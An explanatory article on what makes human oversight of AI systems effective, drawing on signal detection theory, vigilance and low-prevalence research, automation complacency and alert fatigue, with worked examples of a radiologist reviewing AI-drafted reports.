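# What makes human oversight of AI systems effective

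## What a human overseer does and how success is scored

Human overseers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers and police forces rely on this oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses that lawmakers consider high-risk. The job is older than modern AI, and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

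*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. On their account, the overseer monitors the system's operation and outputs, and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Intervening might mean correcting one output, flagging a case, halting the whole process or sending the system back for retraining. Oversight is also deliberate, meaning somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it. Its purpose is to make harm less likely or less severe.

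A radiologist who checks AI-drafted X-ray reports is one example of a human overseer. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) followed 11,980 readings in live clinical care in which radiologists worked with such drafts.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly, to mean governance and review after the fact. They reserve "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use. By that usage, a radiologist who corrects a draft before it reaches the ward is mostly exercising control. They concede that the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, a factory line with a human inspector can be described as an automated line plus an outside check, or as a single system that includes a person. Their distinction is still useful because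 the broad definition can obscure the fact that preventing a harm requires someone who can act in time.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

The broad definition covers some very different working days.

If a radiologist must sign each report before it leaves the system, she is a human "in the loop". If the reports go out automatically while she watches and can pull one back or shut the system off, she is "on the loop". A hospital might instead have a safety officer review monthly figures, with nobody looking at individual reports as they go out. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, add the case where a person examines an output because somebody has contested it. They also note that monitoring can cover every output or only a sample.

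These jobs fail in different ways. A radiologist who must sign every report at least makes a decision about each one, even if it's a bad decision. When she only watches, reports go through unless she objects, and it is hard for anyone else to tell whether she is paying attention. Reading the monthly figures comes too late to help a patient whose report was wrong three weeks ago, but it can reveal faults that no single report shows. For example, the AI may miss slightly more fractures in one group of patients than in another without any individual draft looking discriminatory.

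Gaube and colleagues sort the work into layers. Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm, so it includes signing and live watching. Systemic oversight examines the system's behaviour over many cases and changes the system or how people use it, for instance by retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order a retraining. The layers are roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist may use the AI in her own work, override it on a particular scan, and then report a run of similar mistakes to the safety officer because she can't fix the model herself.

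The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards the real-time layer as the most consequential. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that this layer is the last point at which a person can stop a bad output from taking effect. That is a good reason to want real-time oversight, but a person can't always provide it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs far too fast for anyone to supervise stroke by stroke.

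### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer is effective, meaning actually able to reduce risk, if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

**Causal power** is the ability to change what happens. Suppose the radiologist sees at once that a draft has missed a collapsed lung. She is alert, knows what to do and wants to do it. But the hospital's software has already sent the draft to the ward, and her correction goes into a queue that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. In a similar case in 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the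 EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Causal power includes the authority to halt the system. In extreme cases it also includes having enough time to act, because an overseer can hardly use an override button that works for only a split second.

**Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. A radiologist with full editing rights who sees the draft but not the image lacks it. The EDPS describes a much worse case, the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had little information about the system and inadequate training in it, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots who struggled to override the system may also have lacked sufficient causal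 power. Expertise and ordinary time pressure fall mainly under epistemic access. Independence from the AI's answer also belongs here, because people who see the machine's verdict first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. This is one route to automation bias, the habit of adopting a machine's recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself.

**Self-control**, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow through on it, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Their example is a person who supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't help losing focus. A radiologist at the end of a second night shift is in the same position. She has the authority, images and training to catch a tumour, and she wants to catch it, but she is too tired to concentrate. Her lapse in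 attention is a loss of self-control, although exhaustion also damages her epistemic access.

Alert load is harder to classify, and Sterz and colleagues don't list it. A reviewer who dismisses the four-hundredth warning by reflex seems to have lost self-control in their sense, at least with regard to warnings. But they also discuss the "learned carelessness" that develops when a system is so reliable that inattention has no bad consequences, and they allow that this could be a failure of self-control or of intentions. Alert load probably belongs under both as well.

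**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. In the starkest example from Sterz and colleagues, a racist oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person has the power, knowledge and self-control that oversight requires. Milder cases are surely more common. A hiring manager whose job is to invite only the best-scoring candidates is badly placed to question whether the scores are fair, and a radiologist whose pay depends on the number of reports she signs has a reason not to check too closely. Fitting intentions also include being willing to stop the system, which is different from being permitted to stop it. Accountability can help or hurt. A person who must explain her decisions may take more care, but one who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful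 output through to avoid the paperwork.

Sterz and colleagues point out that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. So if a hospital has a radiologist oversee a system she can't correct, on their account she isn't responsible for its errors, whatever her job description.

The requirements are deliberately vague, because how much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting and effectiveness comes in degrees. The list is therefore much more useful for working out why an overseer is failing than for finding out whether she is. A hospital that wants to know how many bad reports are getting through has to count them.

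### Monitoring as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight requires reliable error detection and that signal detection theory is the right tool for studying how well people detect errors. Statisticians and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s to describe how people make yes-or-no judgements from noisy evidence. Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the unfair outputs that an overseer missed.

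Suppose the AI drafts 1,000 reports, of which 5% are wrong. The radiologist catches 80% of the wrong ones and also rejects 10% of the sound ones. There are four possible outcomes:

| | She objects | She approves |
|---|---|---|
| Report is wrong (50) | 40 hits | 10 misses |
| Report is sound (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct approvals |

Two of these percentages are close to measured ones, while the 10% for false alarms is just a round number. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, had nine radiologists review reports on 600 chest X-rays without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI's reports and 3.0% of those written by radiologists. The researchers call these rates comparable, though the difference was statistically significant in their own test.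 For the 80%, the review article *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which Gertz and colleagues used 200 radiology reports seeded with common errors such as omissions and left-right confusions. Attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0% of the errors, and senior radiologists caught 89.3%. Such errors may well be easier to spot than a misread shadow on a lung.

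Error prevalence, the share of outputs that are wrong, also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Sharma and colleagues' reviewers wanted some change, critical or not, in about 21% of the AI's reports. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises another large chest X-ray study, in which readers accepted only 70.5% of AI reports without changes. They accepted only 73.3% of the radiologists' reports, so human reports are an imperfect standard for comparison.

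When errors are rare, the percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of an overseer's performance. The radiologist in the table got 895 of 1,000 decisions right, or 89.5%, but a colleague who approved every report without reading it would score 95%.

Signal detection theory replaces it with two numbers. Imagine that every report gives the radiologist some feeling that something is off. Wrong reports produce a stronger feeling on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look innocent and some sound reports look odd. Her sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the strength of feeling at which she objects, measured from the midpoint between the groups. The formulas are:

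d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the catch rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the radiologist, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c is about 0.2. She separates good reports from bad ones fairly well and leans slightly towards letting reports pass. The colleague who approves everything shows no sensitivity, because his decision doesn't depend on whether a report is good or bad.

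People with the same d' can differ in percent correct. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares a person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms to another with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first gets 84% correct and the second 74%, but both have a d' of 2.0. They differ only in how readily they say yes (c is 0 for the first and −1 for the second). Wixted also warns against testing people on only one kind of item, a mistake he finds surprisingly common. If a hospital adds 50 bad reports to the radiologist's pile and counts only how many she catches, it can't tell whether she is a skilled reader or rejects everything.

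If she catches every error, z is undefined. The usual fix is to subtract half an error from her count, so 25 out of 25 becomes 24.5 out of 25, or 98%. The simple formulas also assume that the two groups have the same spread, but they often don't in real data.

Does the separation matter in practice, or is it bookkeeping? An experiment by Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, suggests that it matters. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked unaided. Some saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, and neither did d'. But c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34 in the three groups that saw a recommendation, so those people needed less evidence before they declared a theme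 present. In the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, c stayed close to that of people working alone. Anyone who had looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the recommendations changed nothing. (The participants were members of the public who made 20 judgements each, so this is a lead rather than a law.)

Measuring d' and c separately also helps a hospital decide what to fix. If the radiologist's d' is low, she can't reliably tell good drafts from bad. Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether the relevant cues reach her, whether she notices them and whether she interprets them correctly. For example, her screen may not show the patient's earlier scans. If her d' is fine but her c is too high, more information won't help much, because she already sees the problem and lets it go. The hospital can instead change her instructions or incentives, which move the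 criterion.

### Three standards of success

People can disagree about whether the radiologist is succeeding even when they have good numbers. Gaube and colleagues rank three standards from least to most demanding: safe handover, error detection and synergy.

Handover means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the AI declines to draft a report on an unusual scan and passes it to the radiologist, she succeeds by reading it properly from scratch. Success depends as much on the AI passing on the right cases as on her reading. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over in atypical situations, since many can't assess their own limits, and some have no way to pass a case on even when they register high uncertainty. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so the truck couldn't trigger a handover,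 and the crash was fatal.

The hit rate measures error detection, the standard that requires the overseer to find bad outputs and decide whether to override them. A radiologist can meet one standard and fail the other. She might be excellent at reading a scan without AI help but poor at finding the one false sentence in a fluent AI-written report.

Synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A good catch rate isn't enough, because the overseer's own mistakes also count. Suppose the AI used by the radiologist in the table only labels each scan normal or abnormal instead of drafting reports, and her objection flips the label. Her 40 hits correct 40 wrong labels, but her 95 false alarms make 95 correct labels wrong. The number of wrong labels rises from 50 to 105, so the two together do worse than the AI alone.

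She could do better by objecting less. The table below keeps her d' at 2.1 and moves only her criterion:

| Criterion (c) | Errors caught (of 50) | Sound labels rejected (of 950) | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.22 | 40 | 95 | 105 |
| 1.00 | 26 | 19 | 43 |
| 1.39 | 19 | 7 | 38 |

The last row is the best total she can reach with that sensitivity if every mistake is equally bad. To reach it, she lets through more than 60% of the AI's errors. So an overseer can catch a respectable share of the AI's errors and still make the overall result worse, or catch very few and improve it. This means the standards don't rank quite as neatly as their order suggests. Mistakes also aren't usually equally bad, since missing a collapsed lung tends to be far worse than taking an unnecessary second look. A hospital that weighs the two differently will want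 a different criterion.

A lot hangs on what happens after an objection. Go back to drafted reports, where the radiologist rewrites whatever she rejects. If her rewrites contain critical errors at the 3.0% rate that Sharma and colleagues found in radiologists' own reports, then the 135 reports she rejects will include about 4 bad ones. Add the 10 misses and the total is 14 bad reports in 1,000, against 50 for the AI alone and 30 for the radiologist alone. That is synergy, with the same hits and the same false alarms as before. (It is also somewhat generous to her, since the reports she rejects are probably harder than average.)

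Results that good seem to be unusual. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, summarises the research as showing that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, adding the person tends to lower accuracy. In the article's example, an AI is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%, which raises the question of how often the doctors could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This is a reasonable doubt but not a decisive one, because a doctor who is worse on average can still help if she makes her mistakes on different patients from the AI.

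A hospital might want efficiency as well as accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that radiologists documented their readings 15.5% more efficiently with AI drafts, with no change in clinical accuracy. That result would be a success for a hospital short of radiologists, but not for one that hoped to catch more disease.

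## Sustained attention when errors are rare

An overseer's sensitivity and criterion can both drift during a shift, even if the cases stay equally hard. The best-known drift is the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals as monitoring goes on. Research on it began in the Second World War, when British aircrews watching radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of them as the watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter that reviews the research for tank crews, notes that these aircrews were trained and had an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

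### Mackworth's clock

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth devised and reported in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, one step per second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between.

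Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. People who took the break recovered completely. Another group kept watch for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when someone phoned after an hour and urged them to try harder. The interruption probably helped more than the encouragement, because Mackworth also told some participants to be on high alert, and to expect more signals, when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, and this made no difference.

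Many later experiments confirmed the decline, though its timing varies. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, it is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which performance drops within three minutes. Most pictures in the task appear for 0.8 seconds, and participants respond only to the few that last 1.12 seconds. A hospital therefore can't treat the half hour from Mackworth's clock as a safe length of watch for every kind of monitoring.

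### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

If a radiologist catches fewer bad drafts at the end of the evening, she may have become worse at telling them from good ones (lower sensitivity, or d'), or she may want more evidence before she objects (a stricter criterion). Psychologists have argued for six decades about which of these explains the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the argument to 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while d' held steady. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who had people watch for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that d' fell.

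At first the evidence favoured Broadbent and Gregory. In the 1970s John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of it and concluded that the criterion consistently tightens. He found that d' seldom fell significantly, and when it did, it fell by about 20%. Raja Parasuraman then concluded that d' fell only if events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss.

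Thomson and colleagues later emphasized a weakness in the pooled result. People in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, so a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Suppose the radiologist catches 90% of bad drafts early in the evening and 75% late, and wrongly rejects none of a few hundred sound drafts at either time. Her calculated d' falls by about 0.6. But if only her criterion had changed, her false-alarm rate would also have fallen, perhaps from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, and a few hundred drafts are too few to show that change.

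To get round the problem, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words and look for names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in names of animals without four legs as decoys, which drew enough false alarms to measure. The researchers compared responses to targets and decoys and found that people's criterion for responding had become stricter, but their sensitivity had not fallen.

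Another experiment in Klein and Feltmate's review measured detection at several signal strengths, early and late in the watch. Late in the watch, people were less sensitive to signals, used a stricter criterion for reporting them and had more lapses, in which they failed to respond however strong the signal was. But when researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that it would be a mistake to reject them all.

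A radiologist whose attention lapses for ten seconds makes no hits and no false alarms during that time, so her results make her seem more reluctant to report problems, less able to detect them, or both. Telling her to report problems more readily won't help, because she isn't weighing the evidence during the lapse.

### Rival causes

One family of theories holds that people lapse because keeping watch is hard, though it looks easy. Sustained attention, according to these theories, draws on a limited mental resource that runs down faster than the watcher can restore it. People who have just finished a vigilance task rate its workload as high. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites ratings above those for mental arithmetic and grammatical reasoning. It also cites an experiment in which three hours of watching for brighter lights raised levels of stress hormones.

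According to underload theories, the task instead offers too little to do, so people respond automatically or their minds wander to something more interesting. The workload ratings are consistent with this, since forcing oneself to attend to something dull can be tiring. Mackworth's telephone call also fits underload rather well, because a short message could more plausibly bring back a wandering mind than refill an exhausted resource.

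A third approach treats inattention as closer to a choice. Watching a screen takes time away from other activities, and the longer nothing happens on it, the more appealing those activities seem. As early as 1963, Jerison and Pickett emphasised the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display at all. If they were right, how much the job is worth to the watcher should matter as much as how long she has been doing it.

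Learning could explain a stricter criterion without any of these accounts. Many participants start by expecting more signals than they get. Klein and Feltmate discuss an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for the idea that people gradually report fewer signals until their reports match the true rate. Rest won't change this, because they are adjusting correctly to how often signals occur. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will cover everything, and they think each has some truth in it. That seems right, because the same name is used for many different failures.

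### The laboratory and the job

A radiologist might object that none of this describes her, because she knows her work, cares about the result, and sees varied cases. In the typical experiment, a volunteer with nothing at stake watches faint, meaningless flashes that vanish in a moment.

Part of this objection is sound. Broadbent himself concluded that detections don't decline when signals aren't brief. An AI-drafted report stays on the screen until the radiologist deals with it, so the results from Mackworth's clock may not apply well to her job. They apply better to someone who watches a live system and must catch a brief fault as it happens. Complexity matters too, but its effect varies between studies. When Jerison had people watch three displays at once, performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours,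 although their observers missed many signals throughout.

Training and high stakes are weaker grounds for confidence, because the radar operators had both. In a simulation of sentry duty, Johnson and McMenemy had soldiers stand in a foxhole position for three hours and fire a rifle simulator at pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. The soldiers became slower to detect targets, and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. Johnson and McMenemy recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

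Laboratory results can also understate the decline in detection, because many real signals are far rarer than Mackworth's 36 an hour. When Baddeley and Colquhoun varied signal frequency from 2% to 36% of events, observers' criterion for reporting a signal tightened more over time at the lower frequencies. Since laboratory figures may overstate or understate the decline in a given job, a hospital that wants to know how fast its own staff decline has to measure it.

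### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, apart from any effect of how long they have been watching. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed it with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their searchers missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

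The low-prevalence effect matters for oversight because it occurs in searches where the image stays in view until the searcher moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these searches with the older vigilance experiments and gives the example of breast screening, where three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. Expertise doesn't fully prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and that drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare.

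*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one, with fewer hits and fewer false alarms, and decide faster that nothing is there. Searchers also look directly at fewer objects in each image, and they are unlikely to recognise a knife they haven't looked at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another account, in which people's minds wander more often when targets are scarce, and they miss targets that appear during these lapses.

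The effect is hard to reduce. In a later set of seven experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried methods such as having two searchers work together, forcing slower responses and mixing in more common targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, placed among the ordinary trials, raised detection of rare targets. These bursts also raised false alarms, which suggests that much of the gain came from searchers being more willing to report a target.

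### Why missing rare errors can be rational

In the earlier example of an AI that only labels scans, an objection from the radiologist flips the label. When 5% of the labels were wrong, she made the fewest mistakes overall by letting most of the wrong ones through. This result follows from the odds and doesn't depend on her being tired.

Let p be the error prevalence, and let x be the strength of her feeling that a label is wrong, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. With equal spreads, a feeling of strength x is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a wrong label as from a sound one. Before she looks, though, sound labels outnumber wrong ones by (1 − p)/p to one. Objecting is the better bet only when the evidence outweighs those odds:

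e^(d'x) > (1 − p)/p

Taking logarithms gives the criterion that minimises total mistakes:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

Her catch rate is then the share of wrong labels that produce a feeling stronger than c. With d' at 2.12, the results are:

| Error prevalence | Best criterion (c) | Catch rate | Sound labels rejected | Wrong labels per 1,000 before review | Wrong labels per 1,000 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
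| 50% | 0 | 86% | 14% | 500 | 145 |
| 5% | 1.39 | 37% | 0.7% | 50 | 38 |
| 0.5% | 2.50 | 8% | 0.02% | 5 | 4.8 |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and concentration are the same in every row, and only the share of wrong labels changes. When 0.5% of labels are wrong, her review removes about one wrong label in every 5,000 scans. If she objected any more readily, she would add more mistakes than she removed.

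Wolfe's searchers in fact held up better than this arithmetic would predict. If they had been unbiased at 50% prevalence, missing 7% of targets would imply a d' of about 2.95, and someone with that sensitivity who only wanted to minimise mistakes would miss about 53% at 1% prevalence. They missed 30%. (This is a rough comparison, since it assumes equal spreads and treats each bag as a single judgement.)

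When a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the formula becomes c = ln((1 − p)/(kp))/d'. At 5% prevalence, sound labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so setting k at 19 returns the criterion to zero and the catch rate to 86%.

She now catches 43 of the 50 wrong labels but also rejects 137 of the 950 sound ones, so about three of every four objections are mistaken. If each miss counts as 19 points of harm and each false alarm as one, the total is 950 points without her, about 604 if she minimises the number of mistakes, and about 275 if she weighs them by harm. The extra objections are well worth it by that measure. But a hospital that tells her to focus on avoiding misses, and then complains about every unnecessary second look, is asking her to apply two different criteria.

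Rewards can improve the detection of rare targets, though perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

The rational account treats d' as fixed, but a searcher who looks at fewer objects or lets her mind wander gathers less evidence, so her d' falls as well. Changing her incentives might correct a badly placed criterion and still leave her missing things she never looked at.

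### Automation complacency

People who oversee a machine also form a view of how reliable it is. Automation complacency means checking the machine less closely than its real reliability warrants. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the system's failures than those with alternating reliability.

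*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the same design, gives the details. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, of which the system caught 14 at high reliability and nine at low reliability. The 24 participants had up to ten seconds to respond to each one it missed. In the variable group, detection rose above 80% after the fourth block. In the constant group it stayed low, with no significant difference between constantly high and constantly low reliability.

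That last result suggests that complacency involves more than trusting a good machine too much, since people relaxed just as much with a system that missed seven of 16 malfunctions. The results fit Parasuraman and colleagues' prediction that people would settle early on a fixed view of a system that behaved steadily. The more successful group did no worse at steering and fuel management, so its vigilance didn't come from neglecting other work. When the researchers turned the automation off, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up.

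The effect depended on people having other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only job, however reliability varied. This is compatible with Mackworth's results, because the malfunctions that the automation missed in the flight simulation came at least every few minutes and stayed on the display for seconds. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A hospital creates the same conditions when it gives a radiologist phone calls and urgent scans to handle while she monitors the AI. If she has only the AI to watch, she may get bored instead.

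### Remedies

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's half-hour rest restored performance completely, and much shorter pauses can help. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. But breaks don't change how often items are wrong, so there is little reason to expect them to prevent the low-prevalence effect. Breaks also don't replace sleep. In one simulated radar task, people detected 100% of targets after 6 hours awake but only 70% after 66 hours.

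Rotation should work to the extent that the new task is a real change, though the evidence here is thinner and more mixed. People normally detect less when events come quickly, but alternating between equivalent visual and auditory displays removed this effect. In a study by Warm and colleagues, however, people who alternated one-hour monitoring tasks with data entry over three 12-hour days became increasingly drowsy and strained, especially when the data entry was heavy. Moving a tired radiologist from one screen task to another may therefore give her little rest.

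Adding a second person does not reliably improve monitoring. In some experiments, teams of monitors detected more than individuals, but in others they did no better, and in at least one they did worse. Klinger found that having another person present helped only if that person could see how well the monitor was doing.

In Mackworth's experiments, feedback on hits and misses reduced or eliminated the decline, and later studies support using it in training. Feedback is harder to give on the job, because an experimenter knows at once which signals the observer missed, while a hospital may not learn of a bad report for months, if ever. One answer is to plant known errors among the real cases, as in a seeded test, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. False feedback can also reduce the low-prevalence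 effect, as the paper on motivation states in its title, but it is hard to imagine a hospital deceiving its radiologists for long.

Training can help more than urging people to pay attention if the target is always the same. After several hundred practice trials, Fisk and Schneider's participants could detect their targets automatically, and their performance no longer declined. A radiologist checking AI drafts has no fixed target, since the next error may be a missing word or an invented fracture. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues more generally against relying on training or willpower, noting that even experienced meditators have lapses, and favors fitting the technology to the limits of attention.

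The flight simulation suggests that overseers stay more alert when a system's reliability visibly changes, but varying the overseer's task is more practical than periodically making a medical AI worse. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points that the AI had awarded wrongly, guided by a sense of its strengths and weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task and did not establish that the preferred methods catch more errors. Still, searching where the AI is weak has an advantage that better motivation doesn't, because errors are more common there. Each doubtful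 answer is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the overseer has better reason to object.

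## Alert fatigue and habitual approval

Many overseers have too much to respond to, whereas the vigilance decrement comes from having too little. A doctor who prescribes by computer may see dozens of safety warnings in a day, and a programmer working with an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of its commands. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings or approving requests after seeing too many that did not matter.

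Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where software has long warned doctors about the drugs they prescribe. This reverses the roles in AI oversight, because the computer is checking the doctor's decision. But the doctor still has to pick out a few important warnings from many unimportant ones, and can dismiss each with one click.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a hospital runs a checking program over 10,000 AI-drafted reports, of which 1% are wrong. The program flags 90% of the wrong reports and 5% of the sound ones. That is 90 of the 100 wrong reports and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so the radiologist receives 585 alerts, and only 90 of them (about 15%) are for reports that are actually wrong.

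If h is the program's hit rate, f its false-alarm rate and p the error prevalence, then the share of alerts that are real is:

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Because sound reports are so common, f matters far more than h:

| Checking program | Alerts per 10,000 reports | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Flags every error | 595 | 100 | 17% |
| Flags only 1% of sound reports | 189 | 90 | 48% |
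| As above, but only 0.1% of reports are wrong | about 509 | 9 | 2% |

A radiologist who dismissed all 585 alerts without reading them would be right 85% of the time, but she would miss every error the program had found.

Alerts that are mostly false can still help a reviewer who keeps reading them. Take the radiologist from the earlier examples, with a d' of 2.12. If she reviews all 10,000 reports without the program, the criterion that minimises her mistakes catches 13 of the 100 errors. Among the flagged reports, where about one in six is wrong, it catches 54. (This assumes that flagged reports are no harder to judge than the rest.)

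Some real systems do worse than the one in the example. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes a hospital where software raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders. Reviewers examined 382 of the alerts and judged 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher.

### How often doctors are right to override

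Doctors override most drug-safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

Doctors are often right to override medication alerts. For example, a doctor may know that the patient has taken the drug before without an allergic reaction. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 alerts in which 53% of overrides were appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for advice about patients' kidney function.

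In an intensive-care study summarised by CRICO, a malpractice insurer for Harvard-affiliated hospitals, about four in five alert overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. Such harm seems uncommon. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes a review of more than 47,000 overridden intensive-care alerts that identified seven adverse drug events.

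Doctors seem to override useful alerts too, which they would do less often if they were only filtering out useless ones. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, although reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The 40 prescribers who had triggered more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5%, compared with 70% for everyone else. Alert fatigue would produce such a gap, but prescribers who triggered more alerts may also have had different patients.

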